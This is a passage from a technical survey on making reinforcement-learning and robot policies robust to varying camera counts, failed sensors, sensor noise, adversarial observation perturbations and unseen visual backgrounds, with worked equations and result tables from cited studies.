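*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* uses one network to generate the weights of another from the positions of probes in a simulated flow. The second network turns the probes' readings into actions. The main test used eight probes in a one-dimensional chaotic system. When the researchers moved the probes at random, typically by about 2% of the system's length, policies trained on a single layout did much worse. Varying the positions during training made the policy far more robust to such shifts.

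Only the part of this design that processes the positions is permutation invariant, although the paper describes the whole design that way. The readings enter an ordinary network in a fixed order. Swapping two probes in the list, along with their positions, would leave the generated weights the same but reorder the readings, so the action would generally change. The number of probes is also fixed. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose agents receive a list of objects in a game, avoids the dependence on order by averaging over the objects after a transformer has processed them. Agents without this kind of encoder failed when the researchers shuffled the list.

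Cameras are a more practical case, since their number often changes from one workplace to the next. Many vision-language-action models take their images in a fixed order, and each extra camera lengthens the input. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) adds a second visual pathway to an existing model, $\pi_{0.5}$, that accepts any number of cameras. An encoder combines each image patch with a description of the camera's position, direction and lens. A fixed number of learned vectors, called scene tokens, gather information from all the patches. As with the fixed queries in AttentionNeuron, the output is the same size however many inputs there are.

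The encoder trains on a random selection of the available cameras in each frame. A second network reconstructs the view from every camera, including those left out, using only the scene tokens. This pushes the encoder to represent the scene as a whole instead of a particular set of pictures. The encoder is then frozen, and the robot policy learns to act from the scene tokens and its usual images.

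The table gives success rates in percent. The researchers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ separately for each number of cameras, while one VersaCamVLA policy covers each row.

| Policy and setting | 3 cameras | 4 cameras | 5 cameras | 6 cameras |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulation | 35.9 | 48.9 | – | – |
| VersaCamVLA, simulation | 52.6 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot | 31.7 | 41.7 | – | – |
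| VersaCamVLA, real robot | – | 53.3 | 65.0 | – |

The simulated results cover 16 two-armed tasks with 100 trials each. Changing the number of cameras did no harm, and going from three to six may have helped slightly. On the real robot, the fifth camera was new at test time. Assuming 20 trials on each of the three tasks, the percentages correspond to 39 successes out of 60 with the fifth camera and 32 out of 60 without it. That is too few trials to be confident that the extra camera improved performance, but a serious failure would have been obvious.

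The size of the summary also affected performance. In simulation, the policy succeeded 55.6% of the time with 192 compressed scene tokens, 50.1% with 48 and 47.5% with 432. Han and colleagues suggest that too many tokens may expose the policy to background details irrelevant to the task.

Every added camera in these tests gave a useful view of the workspace, so the tests did not cover the equivalent of a noise channel, such as a camera pointing at a blank wall. A clear view can also cause trouble, as the overhead camera did when Zhao and colleagues raised the table. The method also needs accurate measurements of each camera's position, direction and lens, so someone must calibrate a new camera before the policy can use it.

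## Losing a sensor or a camera after training

When a sensor fails, the policy loses information, but its network usually still requires a value for that input. The value that the surrounding software substitutes can do more harm than the loss of information.

### What the policy receives instead

Suppose the cart-pole's angular velocity sensor fails while the pole is falling at 2 radians per second. If the software sends zero, the policy reacts as if the pole had stopped. If it repeats the last value, the policy goes on correcting a fall of 2 radians per second even after the pole has swung back. If it sends random values, the policy gets a different wrong velocity at every step. A mask distinguishes a missing reading from a real zero by adding a second number, which is 1 when the sensor works and 0 when it doesn't, so a pole at rest is (0, 1) and a missing reading is (0, 0).

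How misleading a zero is depends on the channel. A zero for the cart's position means the cart is at the centre of the track. Zeros for both $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ are physically impossible, since their squares always add up to 1, and this combination never occurred in training. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), a failed road sensor reads as an empty queue, which gives the controller no reason to turn that lane's light green.

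Researchers have replaced a lost sensor's readings in various ways. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) sets one sensor to zero in one test and to a constant five in another, and *AnyMorph* (2022) replaces broken sensors' readings with random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) shows for cameras that results from one test don't carry over to another. It tests six pretrained robot policies on 40 simulated tasks, with ten trials per case. Each policy uses a camera on the robot's wrist and a third-person camera that views the scene from outside. A stale camera sends delayed, frozen or replayed images. When a camera is removed, the policy either receives only the other view or receives a constant image or a copy of the other view in place of the missing one. The table gives success rates in percent.

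| Policy | Both working | Wrist stale | Wrist removed | Third-person stale | Third-person removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| $\pi_0$ | 92.5 | 21.2 | 7.6 | 32.9 | 48.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.2 | 19.7 | 2.2 | 21.4 | 43.3 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 19.7 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 0.9 |

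$\pi_{0.5}$ performed worse with an outdated third-person view than with that view removed, but better with an outdated wrist view than without one. Each figure averages several kinds of staleness or removal, so small differences mean little.

The length of a failure also matters. In one of the traffic experiments, a working sensor has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step and a failed one has a 0.5% chance of recovering, so each failure lasts 200 steps on average and the sensor is down a sixth of the time. A policy might use memory to cover a gap of one or two steps, but it is unlikely to cover a gap of 200 steps that way.

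A mask works only if something detects the failure. *RAPID* (2026), a platform for robots with interchangeable sensors, notes that earlier work typically assumes the failure has already been detected. RAPID updates its mask when someone connects or disconnects a USB device, so it can detect an unplugged camera, but presumably not one that stays connected and keeps sending the same picture.

### Sensor dropout

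Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced sensor dropout, which removes whole sensors at random during training. Their policy drives a simulated racing car with three sensors: a physical state (speed, position on the track and wheel rotation), a laser range finder and a front camera. The method works as follows:

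1. Turn each sensor's readings into a list of features.
2. Pick one of the seven possible subsets that contain at least one sensor, each with equal probability.
3. Set the features of all the other sensors to zero.
4. Multiply the remaining features by the total number of features divided by the number remaining, so that the sums entering the next layer stay about the same size.
5. Compute the action from these features and train as usual.

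Training therefore maximises the average return over subsets,

$$\sum_{c} p_c\, J(\pi; c)$$

where $c$ is a subset of working sensors and $p_c = 1/7$ is its probability. All three sensors are present in only one case in seven.

In the two-input example, both inputs equal $s$ and the right action is $ps$. Training now includes both inputs, only the first, and only the second, equally often. Without the rescaling in step 4, the best weights are $k_1 = k_2 = 2p/3$, so the action is a third too large with both inputs and a third too small with one. With rescaling, a lone input counts double, so $k_1 = k_2 = p/2$ gives the right action in all three cases.

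Rescaling harms the policy when the inputs are not copies of each other. Suppose the right action is $s_1 + s_2$, where the two readings are independent and have mean zero and equal variance. The best weights are 1 without rescaling but 0.6 with it, so the rescaled policy reacts too weakly even when both sensors work. A network with hidden layers that also receives a mask can avoid this compromise by learning to respond differently to each subset of sensors.

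No training method can recover the value of $s_2$ once its sensor has failed. The best remaining action is $s_1$, which is wrong by exactly $s_2$. *Knockout* (Nguyen, Karaman and colleagues, 2025) describes training with placeholder values as implicit marginalisation, in which the network learns to average over what the missing input might have been. This average is a good substitute only if the other inputs narrow down the missing value.

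In the racing experiments, policies trained without sensor dropout did far worse when they lost the camera, which supplied 87.9% of the features. Policies trained with sensor dropout could still drive without either the camera or the laser. The physical state includes the car's position and angle relative to the centre of the track, and there were no other cars to avoid, so the remaining sensor still provided much of the information needed to drive. With all sensors working, policies trained with sensor dropout had a slightly lower final training score than those trained without it.

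To prevent a sudden jerk when a sensor cuts out, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues also added a penalty for choosing different actions with different subsets of the sensors. With one of their two learning algorithms, sensor dropout alone reduced the variation in steering between subsets from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.014.

Peri, Pandit and colleagues, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (2024), combined random removal with a mask for joint and body sensors. They compared this with an ordinary policy that received either zeros or values predicted from the ten previous states in place of the missing readings. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, returns without failures were 900 to 950. With zeros, the return was 5 to 20 times lower for the worst of the seven sensor failures than for the mildest. Predicted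 values narrowed this range, and masked training did best on average. On Cassie, a more complex two-legged robot, zeros failed completely and predicted values also reduced the return a lot. Peri and colleagues suspect that prediction errors build up, because a wrong value leads to a wrong action and then to states where predictions are worse. They never removed sensors that the robot's underlying controller needed, and state that their method assumes the remaining sensors are sufficient.

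The removal rate in training can be set to match the failures an engineer expects. *RoboPanoptes* (2025), a robot with 21 cameras, blanks each camera independently 5% of the time in training. On average one camera is blank, and all 21 work in about a third of the time steps. This prepares the policy well for an occasional dropped image, but the policy almost never trains with most of its cameras blank.

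### Cameras lost in the middle of a task

*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests two pretrained policies on 18 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator, with 50 scenes per task. Each policy first attempts all 900 scenes with every camera working. For each success, the simulator restarts the same scene and cuts off the wrist camera, both third-person cameras or all cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy took in the first attempt. The score is the share of the original successes that the policy repeats, averaged over tasks.

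The MINT method continues training with some cameras missing. It marks a missing camera with a flag and excludes its placeholder image from the network's attention calculation by adding $\log 0 = -\infty$ to the relevant scores. Softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero, so the placeholder cannot affect the action. MINT can also fill in a missing view for a short time. It extrapolates wrist views from the motion in the last wrist images, and generates third-person views with a world model, a network that predicts future images from the robot's actions. It stops using these predictions when automatic checks suggest they have become unreliable.

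The table gives the results for GR00T N1.5, in percent. The three retrained versions had the same number of extra training steps.

| Version | Success, all cameras | Kept, wrist lost at 30% | Kept, third-person lost at 30% | Kept, all lost at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 45.0 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 |
| Retrained with all cameras, predicted views | 53.2 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 7.9 |
| Retrained with missing cameras | 54.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 15.1 |
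| Retrained with missing cameras, predicted views | 54.4 | 45.7 | 50.4 | 14.7 |

Training with missing cameras did not noticeably reduce performance when all the cameras worked. The retrained policy did better than the original, but this improvement shouldn't be attributed to training with missing cameras, since retraining with all cameras raised success almost as much. Performance may have held up because all cameras were present in 60% of the training examples, compared with one case in seven for the racing car.

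Predicted views helped most when the third-person cameras failed early and the wrist camera still worked. They made almost no difference when all the cameras failed at the same point. Success then depended on the task. The full method repeated 65% of its successes at opening a stand mixer, but none of its 40 successes at moving an object from the counter to the stove. Joint readings may be enough to finish a movement already under way, but they don't show where an object is.

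The benefit also varied between policies. The original $\pi_{0.5}$ solved 40.2% of the scenes with all cameras. After losing the third-person cameras at 30%, it kept 34.0% of its successes, and MINT raised this to 49.7%. After losing the wrist camera at 30%, it kept 16.5%, and MINT made no clear difference (15.6%). The gains for $\pi_{0.5}$ are somewhat inflated because the original solved no scenes in three of the tasks, and the scoring counts each of these tasks as zero.

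In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested short camera outages on a real two-armed robot. The policy receives images from three cameras, the motor currents and a written instruction, and outputs actions in short batches. In the test, all three cameras had a 10% chance of being unavailable for each batch. The test covered six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zipper, with five trials each.

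| Training | All inputs | Intermittent vision loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

Targeted dropout measures how much of the network's attention goes to each type of input, then blanks the type with the largest share in up to 60% of the training examples. A bonus in the training objective rewards a more even spread of attention. The blanking stops before training ends, so the policy finishes training with all its inputs. The two policies had equal totals, but the one trained with targeted dropout never closed the zipper, while the ordinary policy did so in three of five trials. With so few trials per task, this difference could be chance, but the fall from 14 to 2 is too large to be chance.

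The poor result for random dropout is surprising, given that random removal didn't hurt performance in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The random version also lacked the bonus for balanced attention, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. In addition, the random version sometimes blanked the instruction or the motor currents, whereas Jiang and colleagues removed only cameras.

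### Policies built from one part per sensor

Another option is to train a separate policy for each sensor and combine their outputs. This suits diffusion policies, because each refinement step subtracts an estimate of the noise in a candidate action. If $\epsilon_i$ is the estimate based on sensor $i$, the combined estimate is

$$\epsilon = \sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i$$

and in principle an engineer can drop a failed sensor by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others. *Modality-Composable Diffusion Policy via Inference-Time Distribution-level Composition* (2025) combines individually trained policies in this way, with weights that someone chooses in advance. The component policies need no further training.

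Fixed weights work poorly when the useful sensor changes during a task. In *Multi-Modal Manipulation via Multi-Modal Policy Consensus*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a robot reaching into an opaque container. Vision guides it for 90% of the movement, but once the gripper is inside, only touch helps. A single network trained on both inputs joined together tends to treat touch as noise because it is rarely useful. They therefore train separate parts for vision and touch, and a router network that sets the weights of these parts from the current inputs. Engineers can add or remove parts without retraining the whole policy, but the router also receives the inputs from every sensor, so it too needs a way to handle a missing one.

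Combining parts can't replace information that only the lost sensor measured. For example, a touch policy can't locate an object across the table. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that even methods designed for robustness recover little when a camera fails completely. It proposes retrieval instead of retraining, but Jiang and colleagues classify its evaluation as open-loop, meaning that the policy's actions don't affect what it observes next. The driving experiments with causal confusion showed that a policy can score better than another in open-loop evaluation but perform worse in use.

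### Finding out which sensor a policy relies on

The most direct way to measure how much a policy relies on a sensor is to run the policy without it. In *LIBERO-VPro*, five of the six policies did worse without the wrist camera than without the third-person camera, while LaWAM did worse without the third-person camera. This pattern may not carry over to another robot. In simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 43% of the time without the third-person camera. On a real robot arm, *LIBERO-VPro* replaced the third-person camera's image with a black frame, and successes fell from ten out of ten to none on a pick-and-place task and to one on a pushing task.

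Averages over tasks can also hide that different tasks depend on different cameras. Jiang and colleagues cut off cameras at 30% of the completion time. When $\pi_{0.5}$ lost the third-person cameras, it repeated all 30 of its successes at turning on a tap, but only 9% of its successes at closing a fridge. When it lost the wrist camera instead, it repeated none of its successes with the tap and 70% of those with the fridge.

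Removing one sensor at a time can miss a dependence on redundant sensors. If two cameras show the same thing, a policy may still work if either camera is removed but fail if both are, so a thorough test also removes them together.

Some methods estimate how much a policy relies on each input without running it with inputs removed. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each group of sensors affected the action. The ratio of influence between the camera and the other two sensors was 1.65 without sensor dropout and 1.28 with it, where 1 means equal influence. Shikada and colleagues used each input's share of attention, but they acknowledge that their network mixes images and instructions before the point where they measure attention, so the shares for those two inputs aren't fully separate.

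Chen and colleagues disturbed each input at different moments while the robot retrieved a marker. Vision mattered most at first, and touch became important once the marker was hidden. A single figure for the whole task would not have shown this change.

If success drops sharply when a sensor is removed, the policy depends on that sensor, but the task may still be possible without it. Testing this requires training another policy without the sensor. *ManiFeel* (2025) compared policies trained in simulation with vision, touch or both. On a sorting task, success was 30.3% with vision alone, 39.0% with touch alone and 60.8% with both. On an exploration task, success was 63.5% with touch alone, but adding vision lowered it to 55.6%, much as adding body state lowered success in some comparisons of policies trained with and without it.

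*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) used both comparisons. Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in the image, but leave holes where the measurement fails. The paper trained three policies, each with a different image-processing network, on depth images without holes, then tested them with holes added. With 2% of the depth image missing, success fell by 11, 17 and 28 percentage points. At the hole rate of a real camera, two policies did 14 and 27 points worse than a policy that had never received depth. The third did 4 points worse, which could be chance. Blanking the depth image entirely lowered success by at least another 10 points, so the policies had still been using the depth that remained.

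## Noise on the readings themselves

Even working sensors make small errors. The policy's weights turn an error in a reading into an error in the action, and because the action moves the machine, the effect can outlast the sensor error.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Suppose a linear policy adds up its readings with fixed weights, $a = \sum_i k_i o_i$. Each reading is the true value plus an independent random error with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma_i^2$. In a given state, the variance of the action is then

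$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \sum_i k_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

As with irrelevant channels, small errors add up. If each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings has a weight of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the action has a standard deviation of 1.24.

A neural network responds to small errors in much the same way, except that the slope of its output replaces the weight. This slope varies by state and is steep wherever the policy switches between opposite actions. An error that is harmless in most states can therefore reverse a cart-pole controller's push when the controller is about to change direction.

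### How feedback damps or amplifies the error

Consider a simplified falling pole, whose deviation $x$ from upright grows by 20% at every step unless the controller corrects it. The policy reads $x + \varepsilon$ and responds with $a = -k(x + \varepsilon)$, so

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + a_t = (1.2 - k)\,x_t - k\,\varepsilon_t$$

Each step keeps a share $1.2 - k$ of the old deviation and adds a new error of $k\varepsilon$. If that share lies between −1 and 1, old errors die away and the variance of $x$ settles at

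$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{1 - (1.2 - k)^2}$$

With $k = 0.4$, feedback damps the noise and the variance is $0.44\sigma^2$. With $k = 2$, the variance is $11.1\sigma^2$. On clean readings, both policies shrink the deviation by 20% per step, although the second overshoots each time. They could therefore score equally well in a test without noise, even though noise causes 25 times as much variance with the second policy. If $k$ is below 0.2 or above 2.2, every deviation grows until the pole falls, including deviations caused by noise.

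A controller that ignores its readings is unaffected by noise in them, but it can't correct errors. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to join two objects it is holding, such as a marker and its cap. The policy uses joint angles and object positions estimated from a camera. It completed 48 of 60 real trials, while replaying action sequences that had worked in simulation, without feedback, completed 2 of 60.

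### Training with noise penalises large weights

A common way to prepare a policy for sensor noise is to add random errors to its inputs during training. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ on every reading and the correct action is $a^\star$, the average squared error of a linear policy becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i k_i(o_i + \varepsilon_i) - a^\star\big)^2\Big] = \big(\textstyle\sum_i k_i o_i - a^\star\big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i k_i^2$$

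The last term is a penalty on large weights. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a similar result for neural networks and small amounts of noise, where the penalty is on the slopes of the network's output. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) explains that this penalty makes the learned function flat around each training example.

In the example with a reading and its copy, the penalty shrinks whatever remains of the random starting weights. But it also pushes the policy toward weighting the two inputs equally, so the policy still relies on the copy.

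### Several noisy sensors for one quantity

An equal split is the right choice when the copies have independent errors. Suppose $n$ sensors each read $s$ plus independent noise, the signal $s$ has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the correct action is $s$. If the policy gives each sensor a weight of $w$, its mean squared error is

$$(nw - 1)^2 + 0.25\,n w^2$$

The first term comes from responding too strongly or too weakly to $s$, and the second from the noise. The best weight is $w = 1/(n + 0.25)$, which gives an error of $0.25/(n + 0.25)$. The error is 0.20 with one sensor and 0.059 with four.

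The policy now depends on all four sensors. If one reads zero and the weights stay the same, the error rises to about 0.13, mainly because the policy responds to only 71% of the signal. If two read zero, the error is 0.31, which is higher than for a policy designed for a single sensor. A sensor that becomes noisier can do more harm than one that fails completely. If the noise variance of one sensor rises from 0.25 to 4, the error is 0.27.

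Multiplying the three remaining weights by 4/3 after one sensor fails would reduce the error to 0.077, but something has to detect the failure first. Extra sensors also help only if their errors are independent. If all four share the same error, perhaps from a common power supply, averaging can't reduce it, and the same policy has an error of 0.22.

### How much return policies lose

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tabulates results that Gu and colleagues obtained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm. A policy trained on HalfCheetah without noise scored 5,751. With Gaussian noise added to its readings, it scored 901 at a standard deviation of 0.10 and 616 at 0.15.

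*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) applied similar tests to six simulated locomotion tasks, with 20 training runs per task. It compared SAC with a new method, TERL, which encourages predictable sequences of actions. The table gives the percentage of its noise-free return that each policy kept.

| Policy and tasks | Readings, 0.04 | Readings, 0.10 | Readings, 0.15 | Actions, 0.10 | Actions, 0.15 |
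|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, HalfCheetah | – | 16 | 11 | 66 | 53 |
| SAC, six tasks | 91 | 78 | – | 98 | 96 |
| TERL, six tasks | 93 | 79 | – | 99 | 97 |

In both studies, noise on the readings did more harm than noise with the same standard deviation on the actions. The falling-pole equation suggests this may be because action noise enters the system directly, whereas an error in a reading is first multiplied by the policy's weight. Most robots also have more readings than motors. However, the two kinds of noise have different units, so equal standard deviations don't make them equally severe.

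*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for a navigation task with 64 laser range readings. It compared adding Gaussian errors to the readings with sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one, and the two have no common scale.

It isn't clear why PPO kept 16% of its return and SAC 78% at the same noise level. The studies used different algorithms, tasks and reward functions, and an average over six tasks can hide a large loss on one. Noise of 0.10 is a large error for a joint angle that varies by 0.2 radians but a negligible one for a velocity that varies by 10 metres per second, so reporting noise relative to the normal spread of each reading would make such results easier to compare.

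TERL outscores SAC under noise mostly because it already scores higher without noise. At a noise level of 0.04, TERL's average score relative to the best method on each task was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for SAC, but the percentage of its noise-free return that each method kept differed by only two points.

Some policies trained on fixed recordings also score well under moderate noise. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies for Hopper with 10% Gaussian noise, twice the level it treats as common for real sensors. Its method scored 105 and 108 with two sets of recordings, on a scale where 100 usually represents an expert. It scored 31 with recordings of random behaviour, probably more because of the quality of the recordings than the noise.

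### Random and worst-case errors

Random errors partly cancel, but an adversary can choose errors that all push the action in the same direction. For a linear policy with $n$ readings, each with weight $k$, and errors of at most $\epsilon$, the worst case shifts the action by $nk\epsilon$. If the errors are instead independent and uniformly distributed over the same range, the shift has a standard deviation of $k\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. With Humanoid's 376 readings, the worst-case shift is about 34 times this standard deviation.

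Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised noise on the readings as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary replaces the observed state $s$ with any state from a permitted set $B(s)$, while the true state stays the same. On Walker2d, a PPO policy scored 4,620 without noise, 4,480 with random noise and 914 under the strongest attack, which had the same size limit as the random noise.

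They also proved that the loss cannot exceed a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within $B(s)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that constant is almost 20,000 times the maximum reward, although the discounted return can't exceed 100 times that reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the action probabilities barely change, but it led them to penalize such changes during training. On Humanoid, the penalty raised the score under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074.

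### When noise interferes with learning

Training with noise makes a policy less sensitive to it but makes the task harder to learn. Gu and colleagues found that returns fell especially quickly when noise appeared only at test time, which suggests that training with noise helps. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp's *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Glossop and colleagues (2022) found the reverse on cart-pole. Policies trained on noisy readings did worse than those trained on clean ones, whatever the noise level in the test.

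Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for a million steps on three dm_control tasks. Mild noise on the readings greatly reduced performance on Quadruped run and Humanoid walk, while noise on the actions caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels. They suspected a loss of plasticity, in which a network that has fit its early experience becomes less able to learn from new data, so they reset the actor and critic networks to random weights every 200,000 steps. Resetting helped on the two harder tasks, and its advantage averaged over all three tasks grew with the noise on the readings. On Humanoid walk, however, the advantage was gone at a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The main problem in the hardest settings was that the critics' estimates of future reward grew out of control.

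Earlier work on a different kind of noise explains some of the ways in which randomness disrupts reinforcement learning. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, studied noise inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. They identified three harmful effects:

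- The noise can cause bad actions that end an episode early, so the agent never experiences what would have come later.
- Many algorithms weight each recorded action by how much more or less likely the updated policy is to choose it. Noise makes these weights erratic.
- Noise in the critic makes its estimates of future reward less reliable, and the policy learns from those estimates.

Their remedy, selective noise injection, switches the noise off while the agent collects experience and whenever the critic makes an estimate. The policy's update then mixes two gradients, calculated with and without noise.

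Selective injection can be combined with an information bottleneck, which limits how much of the observation the network can pass on. In a game with randomly generated rooms, the combination solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, while standard methods solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. Much of the improvement came from the bottleneck, but selective injection also improved results on the larger layouts. On CoinRun, ordinary dropout lowered the test score, and selective injection made the drop smaller.

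Real sensors are always noisy, but a simulator has access to the exact state, so it could give the critic clean readings while the policy receives noisy ones. Igl and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing the amount of training noise

A policy trained at one noise level is not ideal at another. In the single-sensor version of the $n$-sensor example, the best weight is 1 for clean readings, 0.8 for a noise variance of 0.25 and 0.5 for a noise variance of 1. The table shows the mean squared error when the noise level during use differs from the level during training.

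| Noise variance in training | None in use | 0.25 in use | 1 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Training with moderate noise adds little error when the sensor is clean and cuts the error by a third when the sensor is very noisy. Training with heavy noise makes the policy respond too weakly, so on clean readings it makes errors that a policy trained without noise would avoid.

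### Errors that persist from step to step

A badly calibrated camera is wrong in the same direction throughout an episode, so its errors don't cancel over time. In the falling-pole example, a constant error of $c$ moves the point where the pole settles by

$$\frac{k\,c}{k - 0.2}$$

This is $2c$ for $k = 0.4$ and $1.1c$ for $k = 2$. The policy with $k = 0.4$ is therefore more sensitive to a constant error, even though it is less sensitive to independent noise. Training with independent noise favours small weights, so it can make a policy more sensitive to constant errors.

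Memory also helps less when errors persist from one reading to the next. If the true value changes slowly, averaging 100 readings with independent errors divides the error variance by 100. If each error is 90% of the previous one plus new random noise, averaging divides the variance by only about six. If the error is constant, averaging has no effect.

Pei and colleagues compared independent errors with a constant offset in simulation. During training, the simulator added new errors to the objects' positions at every step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. On the marker task, the policy scored 1,280. Its score fell to 964 with independent errors of 3 cm, and to 671 with the usual 1 cm noise plus a constant offset of 3 cm.

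A policy trained without object positions scored 338 on the marker task, so even badly wrong positions were better than none. But on a task that involved inserting a syringe plunger, large offsets lowered the score below that of the policy without positions.

The simulator varied mass and friction between episodes, but it varied position errors only between steps, so the policy never trained with a constant position offset. Drawing an offset once per episode would be a natural addition.

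Real tracking errors can also come in bursts. When Pei and colleagues covered parts of stationary objects, most position estimates stayed within 1.5 cm of the unobstructed estimate, but heavy covering caused much larger errors or made the tracker lose the object. On the real hand, the software rejects jumps of more than 6 cm and smooths the remaining estimates before the policy receives them.

Persistent noise can also cause an encoder to lose useful information. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, mixed a four-number signal and a slowly drifting disturbance into 20 readings. As the disturbance grew, encoders trained only to reproduce the readings captured the disturbance and lost the signal almost completely. Encoders trained to predict their own next output kept most of the signal. The experiment did not include a control task, so it doesn't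 show how well a policy would perform with these encoders.

Control theorists have begun to design controllers that account for persistent errors. *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) notes that a controller robust to independent noise may not be robust to correlated noise. In its simulations, a controller designed for correlated noise had lower costs than standard designs when the noise was correlated, and was only slightly too cautious when the noise was uncorrelated.

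*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead takes a finished policy and calculates how far the sensors' behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the expected return falls below an acceptable minimum. One version keeps the departure the same at every time step, which represents a calibration fault better than fresh random noise does.

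## Unseen backgrounds: what fails and by how much

Policies trained on images can lose almost their entire score when a wall is repainted, even though the new paint hides nothing the task requires. Like the error from a badly calibrated sensor, the change lasts for the whole episode, but it alters thousands of input channels at once.

### How a background gets into the policy

Consider one unit in the first layer of a network that controls the cart-pole from images. Suppose it receives some pixels that show the pole and 100 that show the wall:

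$$h = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pole}} w_i o_i + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wall}} w_j o_j + b\Big)$$

If the wall looks the same throughout training, the second sum is constant and acts like the offset $b$. Training only has to get the total right, so nothing pushes the wall's weights to zero. If those weights average 0.02 and repainting the wall raises its brightness from 0.2 to 0.7, the total shifts by $100 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 1$. The pole's own movement may change the total by less than that.

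Training against a black wall is a special case because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input. Black pixels have the value zero, so a weight on a pixel that is always black keeps its random starting value. Most image networks reuse small filters across the whole picture, so the pole and cart still train each filter. But the network never trains on images of the pole against any other colour. A patterned wall also adds edges, which can trigger filters that find objects by their outlines.

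Some parts of the background, such as shadows, carry real but redundant information during training, much like the clouds in *Sonic the Hedgehog*. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) found that its baseline policies tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with the reward but be missing at test time.

### Early tests with new colours and videos

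Luo and colleagues found that SAC usually copes with a video background present during training. In Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark, agents train in one fixed scene and are tested in unseen scenes. Two of its four tests change the colours of the background, the floor and the robot, one mildly and one strongly. The third replaces the sky with a video, and the fourth replaces the whole background, including the floor.

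The table compares SAC trained on randomly cropped images with SODA, Hansen and Wang's method. Random cropping is a common aid to learning. SODA additionally trains the encoder on altered images. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task and method | Mild colours | Strong colours | Video sky | Video everywhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker walk, SAC with cropping | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| Walker walk, SODA | 811 | 692 | 768 | 381 |
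| Walker stand, SAC with cropping | 807 | 644 | 745 | 231 |
| Walker stand, SODA | 960 | 893 | 955 | 771 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, SAC with cropping | 763 | 590 | 373 | 110 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, SODA | 859 | 805 | 758 | 429 |

Scores on the hardest test have since risen a lot. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) compares its method, ACO-MoE, with earlier ones. DrQ relies on small random shifts of the image, and the other methods in the table were designed to withstand visual changes.

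| Method | Cart-pole swing-up | Finger spin | Walker stand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DrQ | 168 | 54 | 278 |
| SODA | 346 | 310 | 406 |
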